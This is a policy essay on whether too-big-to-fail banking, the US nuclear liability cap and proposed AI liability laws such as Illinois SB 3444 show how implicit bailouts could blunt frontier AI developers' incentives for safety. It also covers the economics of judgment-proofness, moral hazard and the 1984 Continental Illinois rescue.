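# Too-big-to-fail banking as an analogy for implicit bailouts of frontier AI firms

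## How a company can avoid paying for all the harm it causes

People call a company too big to fail when its collapse would do so much damage that they expect the state to prevent it. The phrase is associated with banking, where governments have repeatedly rescued large banks without being legally required to. Writers on AI policy now ask whether it also fits frontier AI developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Much of that question concerns liability, a company's legal duty to pay for the harm it causes. If a company's owners expect the state to cover part of the losses from a disaster, they have less to lose and less reason to spend money on preventing it.

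Suppose an AI model causes $500 billion of damage, and a court holds its developer, which is worth $200 billion, responsible for all of it. Even if the developer pays everything it has, the people it harmed will bear the remaining $300 billion of losses unless an insurer or the government covers them. The owners may also lose much less than $200 billion if a statute caps what the company owes, or if the government decides the country cannot do without the company and keeps it going with public money.

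### When the money runs out

A corporation's shareholders have limited liability, which means they can lose the whole value of their shares, but the company's creditors generally cannot take their houses or other investments. When a company owes more than it owns, the people and firms it owes bear the shortfall. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if its assets and insurance are too small to pay a court award in full.

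*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to avoid it. Someone who owns $30,000 will treat an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 like one that makes him liable for $30,000, since he loses $30,000 either way. He may therefore take up an activity that does more harm than good. Shavell's example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. He may also take too little care once he has started, and in Shavell's model people with few enough assets take no care at all. The problem is milder under the negligence rule, where only the careless have to pay, because reasonable care removes the liability altogether. Under strict liability the injurer pays however careful he was, so care only reduces the chance that he will have to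 pay.

For the owners of the AI developer, then, a $500 billion accident and a $5 trillion accident cost the same. The injured people may not see even the $200 billion. A company's market value rests largely on the profits that investors expect, and a disaster can wipe those out. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds that the assets of AI startups are mostly software, know-how and staff, which creditors cannot easily sell and which may walk out of the door. (Trout works for a company that insures AI risks.)

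Insurance could pay for the harm that a company can't, but a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy it. If Shavell's man with $30,000 insured himself for the full $100,000, 70% of his premium would cover losses he would otherwise never bear. For the AI developer, the share would be 60%. Insurers also don't sell cover on the scale the developer would need. Trout estimates that a single company can buy at most about $20 billion.

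The size of this effect on real companies is less settled. Trout reports good evidence for it from studies of environmental damage. But Shavell's model counts only an owner's current assets. The economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, whose work Trout discusses, add the future profits that owners would lose if their company failed. In their model, owners who fear a ruinous damages award can take more care than a fully solvent company would. The effect reverses when owners worry more about failing for lack of profit. They then take less care, because spending on safety makes that failure more likely.

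Trout concludes that judgment-proofness is not the main distortion in the AI industry, and doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash to cover an accident. This doubt rests on intuition, which readers may not share. The point about future profits still matters for rescues, because some rescues let the owners keep those profits.

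### Caps and rescues

A legislature can limit the owners' loss directly by capping what the company must pay, as the United States has done for nuclear power. If a statute capped the developer's liability at $20 billion, its owners would lose $20 billion instead of $200 billion and keep a working company, while others would bear the remaining $480 billion of losses. A cap of $300 billion would not help the owners, because the company would run out of money before reaching it. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a cap for AI developers well above what they could pay, together with compulsory insurance. Such a cap would keep the risk insurable while leaving the owners' own money at stake.

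A state can rescue a company that no law requires it to rescue. When lenders, investors and managers widely believe that the state would do so, economists call their belief an implicit guarantee. If they are right, the owners' losses have a de facto cap, though the cap matters less the less likely a rescue is.

How closely a rescue resembles a cap depends on whom it protects, which the word "bailout" doesn't specify. If the government lends the AI developer money on easy terms, or pays part of the damages and leaves the shares in private hands, it rescues the shareholders. Owners who expect this can keep the gains from a risky product and pass on the worst of the losses. They also keep their claim on future profits, so they no longer have the fear that Evans and Gilpatric describe.

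The government can instead take the company over, cancel the shares and pay the lenders. The shareholders then lose everything, as they would in a bankruptcy, so they still have reason to be cautious, but the lenders no longer do. Lenders who might not get their money back charge a reckless borrower more, attach conditions or refuse the loan. If they count on the state to repay them, they have no need to do any of this, and the company can borrow cheaply whatever risks it takes. Shareholders therefore still get some of the benefit in the years when nothing goes wrong. This probably distorts incentives less than saving the shares would, but it is harder to see.

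Managers can lose their jobs while shareholders keep their shares, or keep their jobs while shareholders lose everything. In the model in *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation* (Chari and Kehoe, 2013), costly bankruptcy gives managers an incentive to perform. A government that buys up a failing company's debts and renegotiates its managers' contracts weakens that incentive.

Customers mostly want the service to continue. A hospital that relies on a developer's models, for example, has little interest in who owns the company. In principle, the state could keep the models running and let shareholders and lenders take their losses. This is harder with a bank, because its depositors are both customers and lenders.

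Suppose the developer pays out its entire $200 billion and the government covers the remaining $300 billion of the victims' losses. The owners lose what they would have lost without the government's payment, so the payment itself does little to weaken their incentives. Their incentives weaken more if the government pays first and never collects from the company. Trout counts such unrecovered relief as a subsidy, along with emergency services that contain the damage and favourable government loans or contracts afterwards. Trout's brief look at the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill of 2010 suggested that such help was quite limited there, although the companies responsible did rely on the government's emergency response.

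### Moral hazard and the promise never to rescue

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears part of the loss. Private insurers try to limit it by charging riskier customers more, leaving the first part of each loss with the customer, carrying out inspections, and sometimes refusing to pay. A government that steps in after a disaster has often charged nothing beforehand, and economists call the resulting moral hazard charity hazard. *Charity Hazard* (Raschky and Weck-Hannemann, 2007), a paper about floods, defines it as people's tendency to go without insurance and other precautions because they count on government relief or private donations. The paper describes the relief as insurance without a premium.

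*Natural Disasters and Governmental Aid* (2017), a study of German homeowners, notes that theoretical work clearly predicts charity hazard while empirical studies give mixed results. Trout and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) extend the term to companies that expect a bailout. The logic carries over well enough, but flood victims, unlike AI developers, did not cause the disaster. A survey of homeowners also cannot show how large the effect would be in a company with finance and legal departments.

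A government could try to end the problem by announcing that it will never rescue anyone, but keeping its word may be very expensive. Kydland and Prescott (1977) illustrate the difficulty in *Rules Rather than Discretion* with the example of a flood plain. Society would prefer that nobody built houses there, and nobody would if they believed the government would refuse to build dams and levees. But people know the government will protect the houses once they are built, so they build them, and the government then builds the levees.

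Buol and Vaughan (2003), in *Rules vs. Discretion*, apply the argument to disaster relief and banks. Supervisors may announce that they will close any bank whose capital, the owners' stake, falls below 5 percent of its assets. But when a bank reaches that point, closing it costs money and supervisors are tempted to leave it open. Bankers who foresee this have less reason to keep their capital up.

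This problem can arise even if nobody is short-sighted or corrupt, because the government makes the best choice open to it at each moment and everyone else can predict that choice. In a 2009 version of their paper, Chari and Kehoe argue that governments find it harder than private parties to stick to a harsh bargain because of fire sales. When distressed companies sell assets in a hurry, prices fall and the losses spread, which matters more to a government than to any single lender. In the published 2016 version, they conclude that even a benevolent government in efficient markets will bail companies out to avoid the costs of bankruptcy, unless something binds it beforehand.

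A government could bind itself to refuse bailouts with a rule that nobody could suspend in a crisis. Buol and Vaughan mention a constitutional amendment as one such rule for floods. They also think that an agency with some independence from politicians and a record of keeping its word might be believed without a rule when it threatens to refuse help. But a strict rule would forbid help even in a disaster nobody could have foreseen.

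Trout (2024) applies the argument to AI in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, saying that governments cannot credibly promise to let a critical industry fail or to leave the victims of a major disaster without relief. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives a reason to think the AI industry is becoming critical in this sense. Since the launch of ChatGPT, the leading AI-related companies have accounted for roughly three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies.

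There are also reasons to doubt that governments would bail out AI companies. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) suggests that delay or inaction after an AI incident may have less catastrophic and less urgent consequences than in a financial crisis, which would make it easier for a government to keep refusing a bailout. Trout's 2025 article points out that a disaster may also turn the public against the industry, and the government could then respond with harsher regulation and give the companies less money or none.

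### Why banks are the usual example

A government's refusal to bail out a company is hardest to maintain when the company is a bank. A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw on any day and lends the money out for years. This suits both savers and borrowers, and it works as long as only some depositors want their money at once. If depositors come to expect a rush of withdrawals, each has good reason to withdraw first, and the result is a bank run. To pay everyone, the bank has to call in loans and sell assets quickly at low prices, and the losses can cause it to fail.

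Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, showed that a run can destroy a healthy bank. In their model, the same bank has two stable outcomes. In one, depositors leave their money in until they need it, and the bank survives. In the other, they all withdraw because they expect everyone else to, and the bank fails. Almost anything could set off a run, including a false rumour.

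Runs also spread from bank to bank, which economists call contagion. According to the Nobel Prize's *The laureates explained the central role of banks in financial crises* (2022), the number of American banks halved in the three years after 1930, often because of runs. Many surviving banks were afraid to make new loans. Recovery was slow partly because a bank's knowledge of its borrowers is lost when it fails, and other lenders need years to rebuild it. A government that lets a large bank fail therefore risks hurting many people who never dealt with that bank, and it may have only days to decide. Deposit insurance, a state guarantee that depositors will get their money back, can prevent a run, but it can also encourage banks to speculate at the taxpayer's risk.

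Companies other than banks can also suffer runs if they fund long-term assets with money they must return at short notice. Douglas Diamond told Brown Alumni Magazine (2023) that "it's not about the bank; it's about the short-term debt". Chicago Booth's *Bank Runs Aren't Madness* quotes a 2009 speech in which Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, made much the same point about the 2008 panic. An AI developer funded by shareholders and long-term lenders has little debt that anyone can call in overnight. If such a company failed after a disaster, it would probably fail more slowly than a bank, giving the government more time to choose whom to protect.

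## Explicit limits on liability: the US nuclear cap and the Illinois AI bill

The best-known liability cap in the United States protects companies that run nuclear power plants. In the 1950s the government wanted private firms to build reactors, but a bad accident could have cost many times what insurers would cover. Neither the electric utilities nor the makers of reactors wanted to stake the whole company on it not happening. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the cap helped to encourage private investment in nuclear power. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors.)

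### Who pays after a nuclear accident

The money for victims comes in two layers. For the first, the owner of each nuclear plant buys $500 million of private insurance against injuries and damage outside the plant. American Nuclear Insurers, which sells this insurance, applies the limit to each site over the whole life of the policy.

If the damage exceeds $500 million, the operators of all large American reactors share the excess equally, whoever caused the accident. They pay into this second layer only after an accident, through what the law calls retrospective premiums. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the maximum at about $158 million per reactor and counts 95 reactors in the scheme. An operator owes no more than about $25 million per reactor in any one year, so paying the maximum would take more than six years. A 2024 edition of the briefing adds a possible surcharge of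 5 percent. With it, 95 reactors would supply about $15.8 billion, bringing the total for both layers to about $16.3 billion.

The industry owes nothing above that total. The Act commits Congress to consider what further help the victims need and requires the president to send it a compensation plan. But Congress would have to approve the money, and the Act does not specify where it would come from. Once 15 percent of the available funds have been paid out, a federal court decides how to share the rest among the claimants.

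Suppose a nuclear accident does $50 billion of damage. The insurers would pay the first $500 million, the reactor operators would pay up to $15.8 billion over several years, and the victims would depend on Congress for the remaining $33.7 billion. This reliance on Congress resembles an implicit guarantee, although it is at least acknowledged in a statute.

The company that had the accident would lose far less than the $16.3 billion total. If it owns one reactor, it would owe about $166 million, or 1 percent of the total, and its competitors would pay nearly all the rest of the second layer. It would also lose the plant, which may be worth billions, and the cap doesn't reduce that loss.

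The scheme has never faced an accident on this scale. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, claims and litigation cost the insurance pools roughly $71 million, according to PPC Land (2026), a news site for the marketing industry. Operators have never had to pay into the second layer. In 2024 Congress extended the Act to 31 December 2065. A reactor licensed before that date keeps its cover after the Act expires.

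### From federal money to an industry pool

The original 1957 scheme relied on the taxpayer. Operators had to buy $60 million of insurance, the most insurers would then sell. The federal government promised to pay up to $500 million more in return for a small annual fee, and the law capped everyone's liability at the combined $560 million.

Congress began to withdraw the federal money in 1975, when it introduced retrospective premiums of $5 million per reactor. Each new reactor added $5 million to the industry's layer and took the same amount off the government's. By 1982, 80 reactors had pledged $400 million and insurers were offering $160 million, for a total of $560 million, so the federal promise to commercial plants ended. From then on the cap could rise as the industry grew, and in 1988 Congress also raised the payment per reactor from $5 million to $63 million.

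Before 1982, the government had promised in writing to pay a fixed sum toward damages below the liability cap. That promise has ended but the cap remains, so the government's exposure is now the open-ended amount above the cap, which it may or may not choose to pay.

People living near two planned plants in North and South Carolina, an environmental group and a labour union challenged the cap in court. They argued that Congress had taken away their right to full compensation and given them nothing adequate in return. A federal district court agreed and struck the cap down, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978).

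The Court treated the cap as ordinary economic regulation, which is unconstitutional only if it is arbitrary or irrational. It held that encouraging private companies to build reactors was a legitimate aim. It accepted the $560 million limit because experts thought a costlier accident very unlikely, and because Congress had committed itself to act if one occurred. The district court had also worried that the cap would encourage carelessness, but the justices replied that the licensing rules were still in force and that the utility would lose its own plant in an accident.

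The Court's answer on compensation matters most for AI. Without the Act, victims could have sued for all their losses, but the utility might have gone bankrupt before paying them in full. They might also have had to prove fault. The Act gave them an assured fund and required the operator to waive most of its legal defences after a serious accident. The justices thought this a fair substitute for an unlimited claim, partly because the utilities were judgment-proof. This argument depends on the fund, since a cap without insurance behind it would have left victims with less money and the same difficulties in court.

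### What the cap is worth to operators

A liability cap benefits operators even in years without accidents, because they don't have to insure against losses above it. The usual estimate of this subsidy is the average yearly damage above the cap. If *L* is the damage from an accident and *C* is the cap, the subsidy is the expected yearly total of *L* − *C* over accidents in which *L* exceeds *C*.

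The estimated subsidy depends heavily on the probability assigned to very rare accidents. An accident costing $100 billion would leave $83.7 billion uncovered today. The subsidy is about $84,000 per reactor-year if the chance of such an accident is one in a million per reactor each year, and about $8.4 million if the chance is one in ten thousand. Accident records are too short to show which probability is closer to the true one.

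The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell made the first such estimate in 1990. They inferred the cost of full cover from the premiums that insurers charged for limited cover and official figures for a worst-case accident. They put the subsidy at about $60 million per reactor-year before 1982, and about $22 million under the higher cap that Congress set in 1988. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected their calculation in 1998 and, with much the same method, got about $2.3 million for the later period. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated the subsidy at $600,000, less than 1 percent of the cost of electricity from a new plant, but warned that the figure was highly uncertain.

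For a fleet of 100 reactors, these estimates range from $60 million to $6 billion a year. Part of the spread comes from the higher cap after 1988, and part from the correction. The rest is harder to remove because economists have to extrapolate from premiums for the first few hundred million dollars of damage, which mostly reflect small accidents, to accidents a hundred times larger. Small changes in the assumed distribution of damage can greatly change the estimated risk of the largest accidents.

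Another problem is that these studies price full insurance, which overstates the cap's value to an operator's shareholders. Even without the cap, a judgment-proof operator would not have paid for all the damage. A utility worth $20 billion, for example, would lose at most that much in the $100 billion accident.

An average may understate how much the cap mattered to the nuclear industry. To bring their case, the plaintiffs in Duke Power had to show that the plants would probably not have been built without the cap, and the courts accepted that they had. A saving of $600,000 a year seems too small to explain that. But a company may refuse a small chance of ruin even if the average cost is low, and reactor makers in the 1950s had little idea how small the chance was. The owners of AI developers may value a cap, or an expected rescue, for the same reason.

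### A nuclear-style cap for AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* proposes to adapt this model for frontier AI developers. Trout would make them liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define these by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, or the target, such as a power grid. Liability would be strict, and it would also be exclusive, so victims would claim from the developer and not from, say, the hospital using its model. American nuclear law gets much the same result by making the operator's insurance cover anyone found responsible. Developers' liability would be capped, and they would have to carry insurance.

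Trout accepts that a cap seems to invite moral hazard, but replies that developers are already partly judgment-proof. A cap well above what they could pay leaves their owners as exposed as before, and the compulsory insurance makes more money available to victims. So the cap is mainly for insurers, who need to know the most they could owe. Without a limit, they would charge prohibitive premiums, if they sold cover at all. Trout also argues that raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would not make developers much more careful. They would instead do less, and society would lose some of the benefits of AI.

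Compulsory insurance is also meant to make developers take account of dangers they may underestimate. Trout suspects that the most successful developers will tend to be the ones who most underestimate the danger, since they hesitate least. An insurance premium turns a distant and disputed loss into an annual bill. In the nuclear industry, insurers also inspect plants and advise on safety. One of the industry's mutual insurers requires its members, the utilities that own it, to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a self-regulatory body. The institute once got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by telling the board and the NRC about warnings the executives had ignored. Utilities have good reason to support this sort of inspection, because they may have to pay for a competitor's accident.

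Unlike the proposed AI cap, the nuclear cap is far below what a large utility could pay, at $166 million per reactor. If Congress copied Price-Anderson faithfully, it would give AI developers the kind of cap Trout advises against. But a cap above what developers could pay would have to rise as they became more valuable. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, was already worth trillions, so a limit of $200 billion would now protect the shareholders of both.

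It is also unclear who would supply the money. Trout thinks a single company can buy $20 billion of insurance, which would cover only a tenth of a $200 billion cap. The nuclear industry fills most of its fund through retrospective premiums, but it can divide them among 95 reactors. If five AI developers provided $200 billion in the same way, each would have to pledge $40 billion and pay it just after a disaster had probably cut the value of all five. Trout leaves strictly uninsurable risks to a separate scheme in which the government insures developers for a fee.

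Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, objects to the nuclear comparison on other grounds. According to PPC Land, he told Politico that scientists know reasonably well which rules prevent nuclear accidents, but that there is no such agreement about AI. He thinks that if the state covered the worst losses without rules as strict as the nuclear ones, it would be giving up on preventing those losses. Trout expects insurers to supply some of the missing knowledge by modelling how accidents could happen, as nuclear insurers did without much accident data. But nuclear insurers could study a few standard types of reactor, while a new AI model may behave in ways its predecessor did not.

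### The Illinois bill

Illinois legislators have considered going much further than a cap. Democratic Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Act, in February 2026. According to the summary in the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), a frontier developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report on its website.

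According to PPC Land, the Illinois bill defines a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must result either from someone making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon with the model's help, or from the model acting without meaningful human involvement and doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or with computing that cost more than $100 million.

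SB 3444 creates a liability shield rather than a cap. An American nuclear operator has to contribute after a serious accident even if it was careful, but only up to a limit. Under the Illinois bill, a reckless developer would face unlimited liability, while a merely careless one would pay nothing, and its victims would get only a published document in exchange for their claim. The bill also sets up no fund and requires no insurance, so it lacks the assurance of compensation that persuaded the Supreme Court in Duke Power.

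Under these thresholds, a developer could owe more for a smaller disaster than for a larger one. Suppose a developer carelessly releases a model that breaks into computer systems on its own and does $900 million of property damage. The shield does not apply, and the developer could owe the full amount. If the damage reaches $1.1 billion, it owes nothing. The shield therefore covers only catastrophic harm, where the owners of a large company would otherwise have the most to lose.

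The protocol has to describe how the company tests for critical harms, which risk levels would make it act, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it monitors released ones. Companies may black out trade secrets, and they may skip the protocol for a new model if they foresee no material difference from one they have already assessed. They can also qualify by accepting the safety requirements of the European Union's AI Act, by giving a federal agency access to their models for testing, or by complying with a similar law in another state. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the EU's code of practice in 2025, and California already required large developers to publish safety frameworks, so the leading companies might have earned the shield with little or no new work.

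The recklessness exception has some force, because a developer that published a risk threshold and then knowingly released a model that exceeded it would give plaintiffs useful evidence. But recklessness usually means ignoring a known danger, which is much harder to prove than carelessness. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) that the law on highly dangerous activities typically disregards the state of mind of whoever caused the harm. She thought the bill set the bar very low.

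OpenAI backed the bill in April 2026. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team testified that state laws were useful if they moved towards a common federal standard, and warned against a patchwork of inconsistent state rules. A spokesperson said that the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. These are reasons for uniform safety rules, but not for freeing companies from liability once they follow them. The best argument for that is probably that nobody knows how a court would rule on a catastrophe involving an AI model, and that developers might do more safety work to meet a clear condition than in response to a vague threat of liability. This argument would be more convincing if the bill's condition were stricter.

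Frontier developers do not all lobby for the same limits on liability. Anthropic opposed SB 3444, which its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". It supported a different Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would require public safety and child protection plans and incident reporting, and would make developers liable for certain harms to children.

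Few others supported the shield. The Secure AI project, which campaigns for AI safety laws, reported that 90 percent of the people it polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability, though answers to such a question depend heavily on its wording. Cunningham himself wrote to Politico that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief for developers. OpenAI told Politico that it wanted a consistent framework with penalties similar to those in California and New York, and it later disavowed the shield. The bill went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026 without having passed the Senate (BillTrack50, 2026).

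In July, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published the opposite proposal, a model bill for legislators titled *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). It uses some of the same thresholds as SB 3444, including 100 deaths, $1 billion of property damage and 10^26 operations, but makes developers strictly liable once the harm passes them. If several developers were involved in one model, each would be liable for the whole loss. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download and modify would remain responsible for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. It could not use contracts to pass its liability on to customers.

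The institute's summary lists neither a cap nor compulsory insurance. A law without either would put everything the owners have at risk, but it would not help victims once the developer ran out of money.

### Federal proposals

Congress's actions could matter more, since a federal law could override the states. In March 2026 the White House published recommendations for AI legislation. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the White House urged Congress to avoid "open-ended liability" that could lead to excessive litigation, and interprets this as a call to limit technology companies' liability for AI risks. But the White House warned against ambiguous standards on "permissible content" in the same sentence, so it may have been concerned with lawsuits over what chatbots write, not with catastrophes.

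Another of the framework's recommendations, which could matter more, opposes state penalties on developers for what other people do with their models. The law firm Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence* compares the possible result to the laws that protect gun manufacturers. A 2005 federal statute blocks most lawsuits against gun makers over crimes committed with their products. A similar rule for AI would protect a developer if a terrorist used its model to design a weapon, but probably not if the model did damage on its own. For misuse, it could protect developers more broadly than SB 3444, because it need not require them to publish anything. But the framework is advice to Congress and does not change anyone's liability by itself.

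By the autumn the administration was speaking more favourably of liability. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks preferred existing liability law to new safety rules. Legal experts told Eastland that existing law might be too weak. Few precedents establish how careful a developer has to be, or how to divide the blame between a developer and the business using its model. A developer's expected legal bill may therefore be low even without a cap.

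Some members of Congress want to increase liability for AI harms. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). A House Democrat's draft, which Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes, would make it easier for injured people to sue developers.

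Senate leaders from both parties have been negotiating a broader bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that it would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models. But the draft would also override state AI laws, and the negotiators had published no text by mid-September. Most claims for injury and property damage in the United States arise under state law, so a broad override could remove them even without a cap, while a narrow one would leave them in place.

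In November, news reports suggested that the White House itself wanted to limit liability. The president's AI task force met on 12 November. According to an unnamed official cited in 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, task force members urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability over cybersecurity incidents for at least 12 months, so that AI companies would be more willing to report them. In October, the task force had threatened developers with unspecified consequences if they failed to report and fix incidents.

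Other accounts of the meeting differ on who would benefit. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), relaying Reuters, describes an effort to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says the relief would go to companies that voluntarily report incidents and vulnerabilities in good faith. That might include both a bank that was attacked and the developer whose model carried out the attack.

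The proposal Reuters described was under discussion, not adopted, and was much narrower than a cap on damages. Regulators could investigate or fine companies less, but agencies cannot cancel victims' claims in court by relaxing their own enforcement. A developer whose model did $500 billion of damage could still face lawsuits for the full amount.

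## Continental Illinois in 1984: what an implicit guarantee is worth to a bank

Unlike the nuclear liability cap, an implicit guarantee isn't written in a statute, so economists look for evidence of it in the prices of bank shares and bank debt. Much of this research goes back to Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank that American regulators rescued in 1984.

### The run and the rescue

Continental was the seventh-largest bank in the United States. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits and deals with failed banks, tells Continental's story in detail in *Continental Illinois and "Too Big to Fail"*. In the mid-1970s Continental's managers set out to make it one of the country's largest lenders to business, and between 1976 and 1981 its domestic business loans grew from about $5 billion to more than $14 billion. Stock analysts admired the results.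 In July 1982, Penn Square, a bank in Oklahoma, failed. Continental had bought $1 billion of its loans, and many of Penn Square's loans to oil and gas explorers were nearly worthless.

Continental was badly placed to survive a loss of confidence. Illinois law kept it from opening branches, so it had few ordinary savers and depended on large short-term deposits, loans from other banks and foreign money markets. The FDIC insured only the first $100,000 of a deposit, so nearly all of a multimillion-dollar deposit was uninsured. In May 1984 rumours spread that Continental was heading for bankruptcy, and overseas depositors began to pull out. Within days it had to borrow $3.6 billion from the Federal Reserve to replace the lost deposits. Sixteen other banks put together a $4.5 billion loan, but the run went on.

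The regulators then arranged $2 billion in support, a quarter of it from commercial banks, and the Federal Reserve said it would meet any further need for cash. The FDIC also promised to protect all of Continental's depositors and general creditors, however large their claims. Even so, money kept leaving, and two months of searching produced no buyer.

In July the FDIC bought $4.5 billion of Continental's bad loans and put in $1 billion of new capital, taking an 80 percent stake. It removed the top managers and the board. Shareholders lost almost everything, though they could still recover something if the FDIC's losses turned out small. Lenders to the bank's parent company lost nothing. The FDIC had wanted to put the new capital directly into the bank, but the parent's debt contracts prevented this, and putting it in through the parent protected the parent's lenders too.

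The government rescued Continental's lenders but let its owners lose their investment. As of 1997, the FDIC estimated that the rescue had cost it about $1.1 billion, or 3.3 percent of the bank's assets, a much smaller share than in several other large bank failures of the period.

The regulators had not seriously considered closing Continental and paying only the insured deposits. Almost 2,300 smaller banks had money there, and by the FDIC's count 66 of them had more at Continental than their equity capital. Congressional staff thought this count overstated the danger, because it ignored deposit insurance and whatever the small banks would recover from Continental's assets. William Isaac, the FDIC's chairman, replied that he had never predicted 66 failures, but the small banks would probably have lost more than $1 billion and some would have failed. Regulators also feared runs on other large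 banks. A week after they announced the first package, shares in Manufacturers Hanover, a New York bank, fell 11 percent in a day because of rumours about the bank.

The rescue cut short an attempt to make large depositors more careful. In 1983 and 1984 the FDIC had dealt with 13 failed banks by giving uninsured depositors only the share of their money it expected to recover. It had hoped to do this at banks of every size, but it paid everyone at the first very large bank to get into trouble, much as the government in Kydland and Prescott's example builds the levees after all.

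### Eleven banks

Later in 1984, Congress questioned Todd Conover, the Comptroller of the Currency, whose office supervises national banks. Conover conceded that regulators could not close any of the 11 largest banks and pay off only the insured depositors, as they might with a small bank. He said he would have preferred otherwise, but there was no way yet to treat large and small banks alike. The *Wall Street Journal* said more bluntly that the government would not "currently allow any of the nation's 11 largest banks to fail", in a report quoted by the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank.

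The protection was not new. In 1980 the FDIC had lent $325 million to First Pennsylvania, a $9 billion bank, and in 1982 it had promised to cover every depositor at Greenwich Savings Bank. But investors now had a figure for how many banks were protected, and could work out which ones they probably were.

O'Hara and Shaw (1990), in *Deposit Insurance and Wealth Effects*, used an event study to examine how bank shares reacted. An event study compares a share's return around an announcement with the return expected from the movement of the whole market. If nothing else happened to the company at the time, the difference measures what investors thought the news was worth. By this measure, shares in the banks that investors took to be too big to fail rose, and shares in the banks left out fell. The size of the effect varied with a bank's size and solvency.

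The shares probably rose because shareholders gain from cheaper borrowing for as long as their bank survives, even though Continental's own shareholders had just lost nearly everything. This would also explain the losses at other banks, if investors expected large depositors to move their money to the eleven banks.

O'Hara and Shaw also found that share prices responded to the policy as the *Wall Street Journal* described it, not as Conover had meant it. An implicit guarantee can therefore be worth money to a company even if officials intended a narrower one or none at all.

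### From an expected rescue to a cheaper loan

According to Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois*, critics of the rescue complained that banks considered too big to fail could borrow more cheaply than their rivals. Economists call this difference a funding advantage. They usually measure it in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), starting from the credit spread, which is the extra interest a borrower pays over a safe government bond of the same maturity.

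The IMF (2014), in its *Global Financial Stability Report* for April of that year, breaks the spread down with a simple formula. (The IMF is the International Monetary Fund.) Let *q* be the chance that a bank gets into serious trouble in a given year and *p* the chance that the government then rescues it. Creditors lose a fraction *S* of their money if there is a rescue and a larger fraction *L* if there isn't. Then

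spread = *q* × [*p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *L*].

Suppose a bank has a 2 percent chance of getting into trouble each year, and its creditors would lose 60 percent without a rescue and nothing with one. If nobody expects a rescue, the spread is 2 percent of 60 percent, or 120 basis points. If investors think there is a 50 percent chance of a rescue, the spread falls to 60 basis points. A bank with $200 billion of such debt would then save 0.6 percent, or $1.2 billion a year. Real spreads also include compensation for uncertainty and for bonds that are hard to sell, so nobody can calculate the perceived chance of a rescue directly from a bond price.

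The formula explains two difficulties found throughout the literature. The first is that the funding advantage depends on *q* as well as *p*. If the same bank's chance of trouble drops to 0.2 percent, the advantage shrinks from 60 basis points to 6, even though investors are just as confident of a rescue. A small funding advantage in a calm year is therefore weak evidence that investors have stopped expecting bailouts.

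Second, protection may lead a bank to take more risk, which hides part of the benefit. Suppose the protected bank raises its chance of trouble to 3 percent. Its spread is now 90 basis points, only 30 less than that of a cautious bank without protection. But the riskier bank would have paid 180 without any hope of rescue, so the true advantage is 90 basis points.

### Comparing bonds

The most direct method compares what large and small banks pay on their bonds. When the IMF did this without adjustment, the largest banks in advanced economies paid about 25 basis points less than smaller banks on average between 2003 and 2013. In the United States, however, they paid more for most of the period. Some people in the industry took this to mean that the subsidy was negligible or negative.

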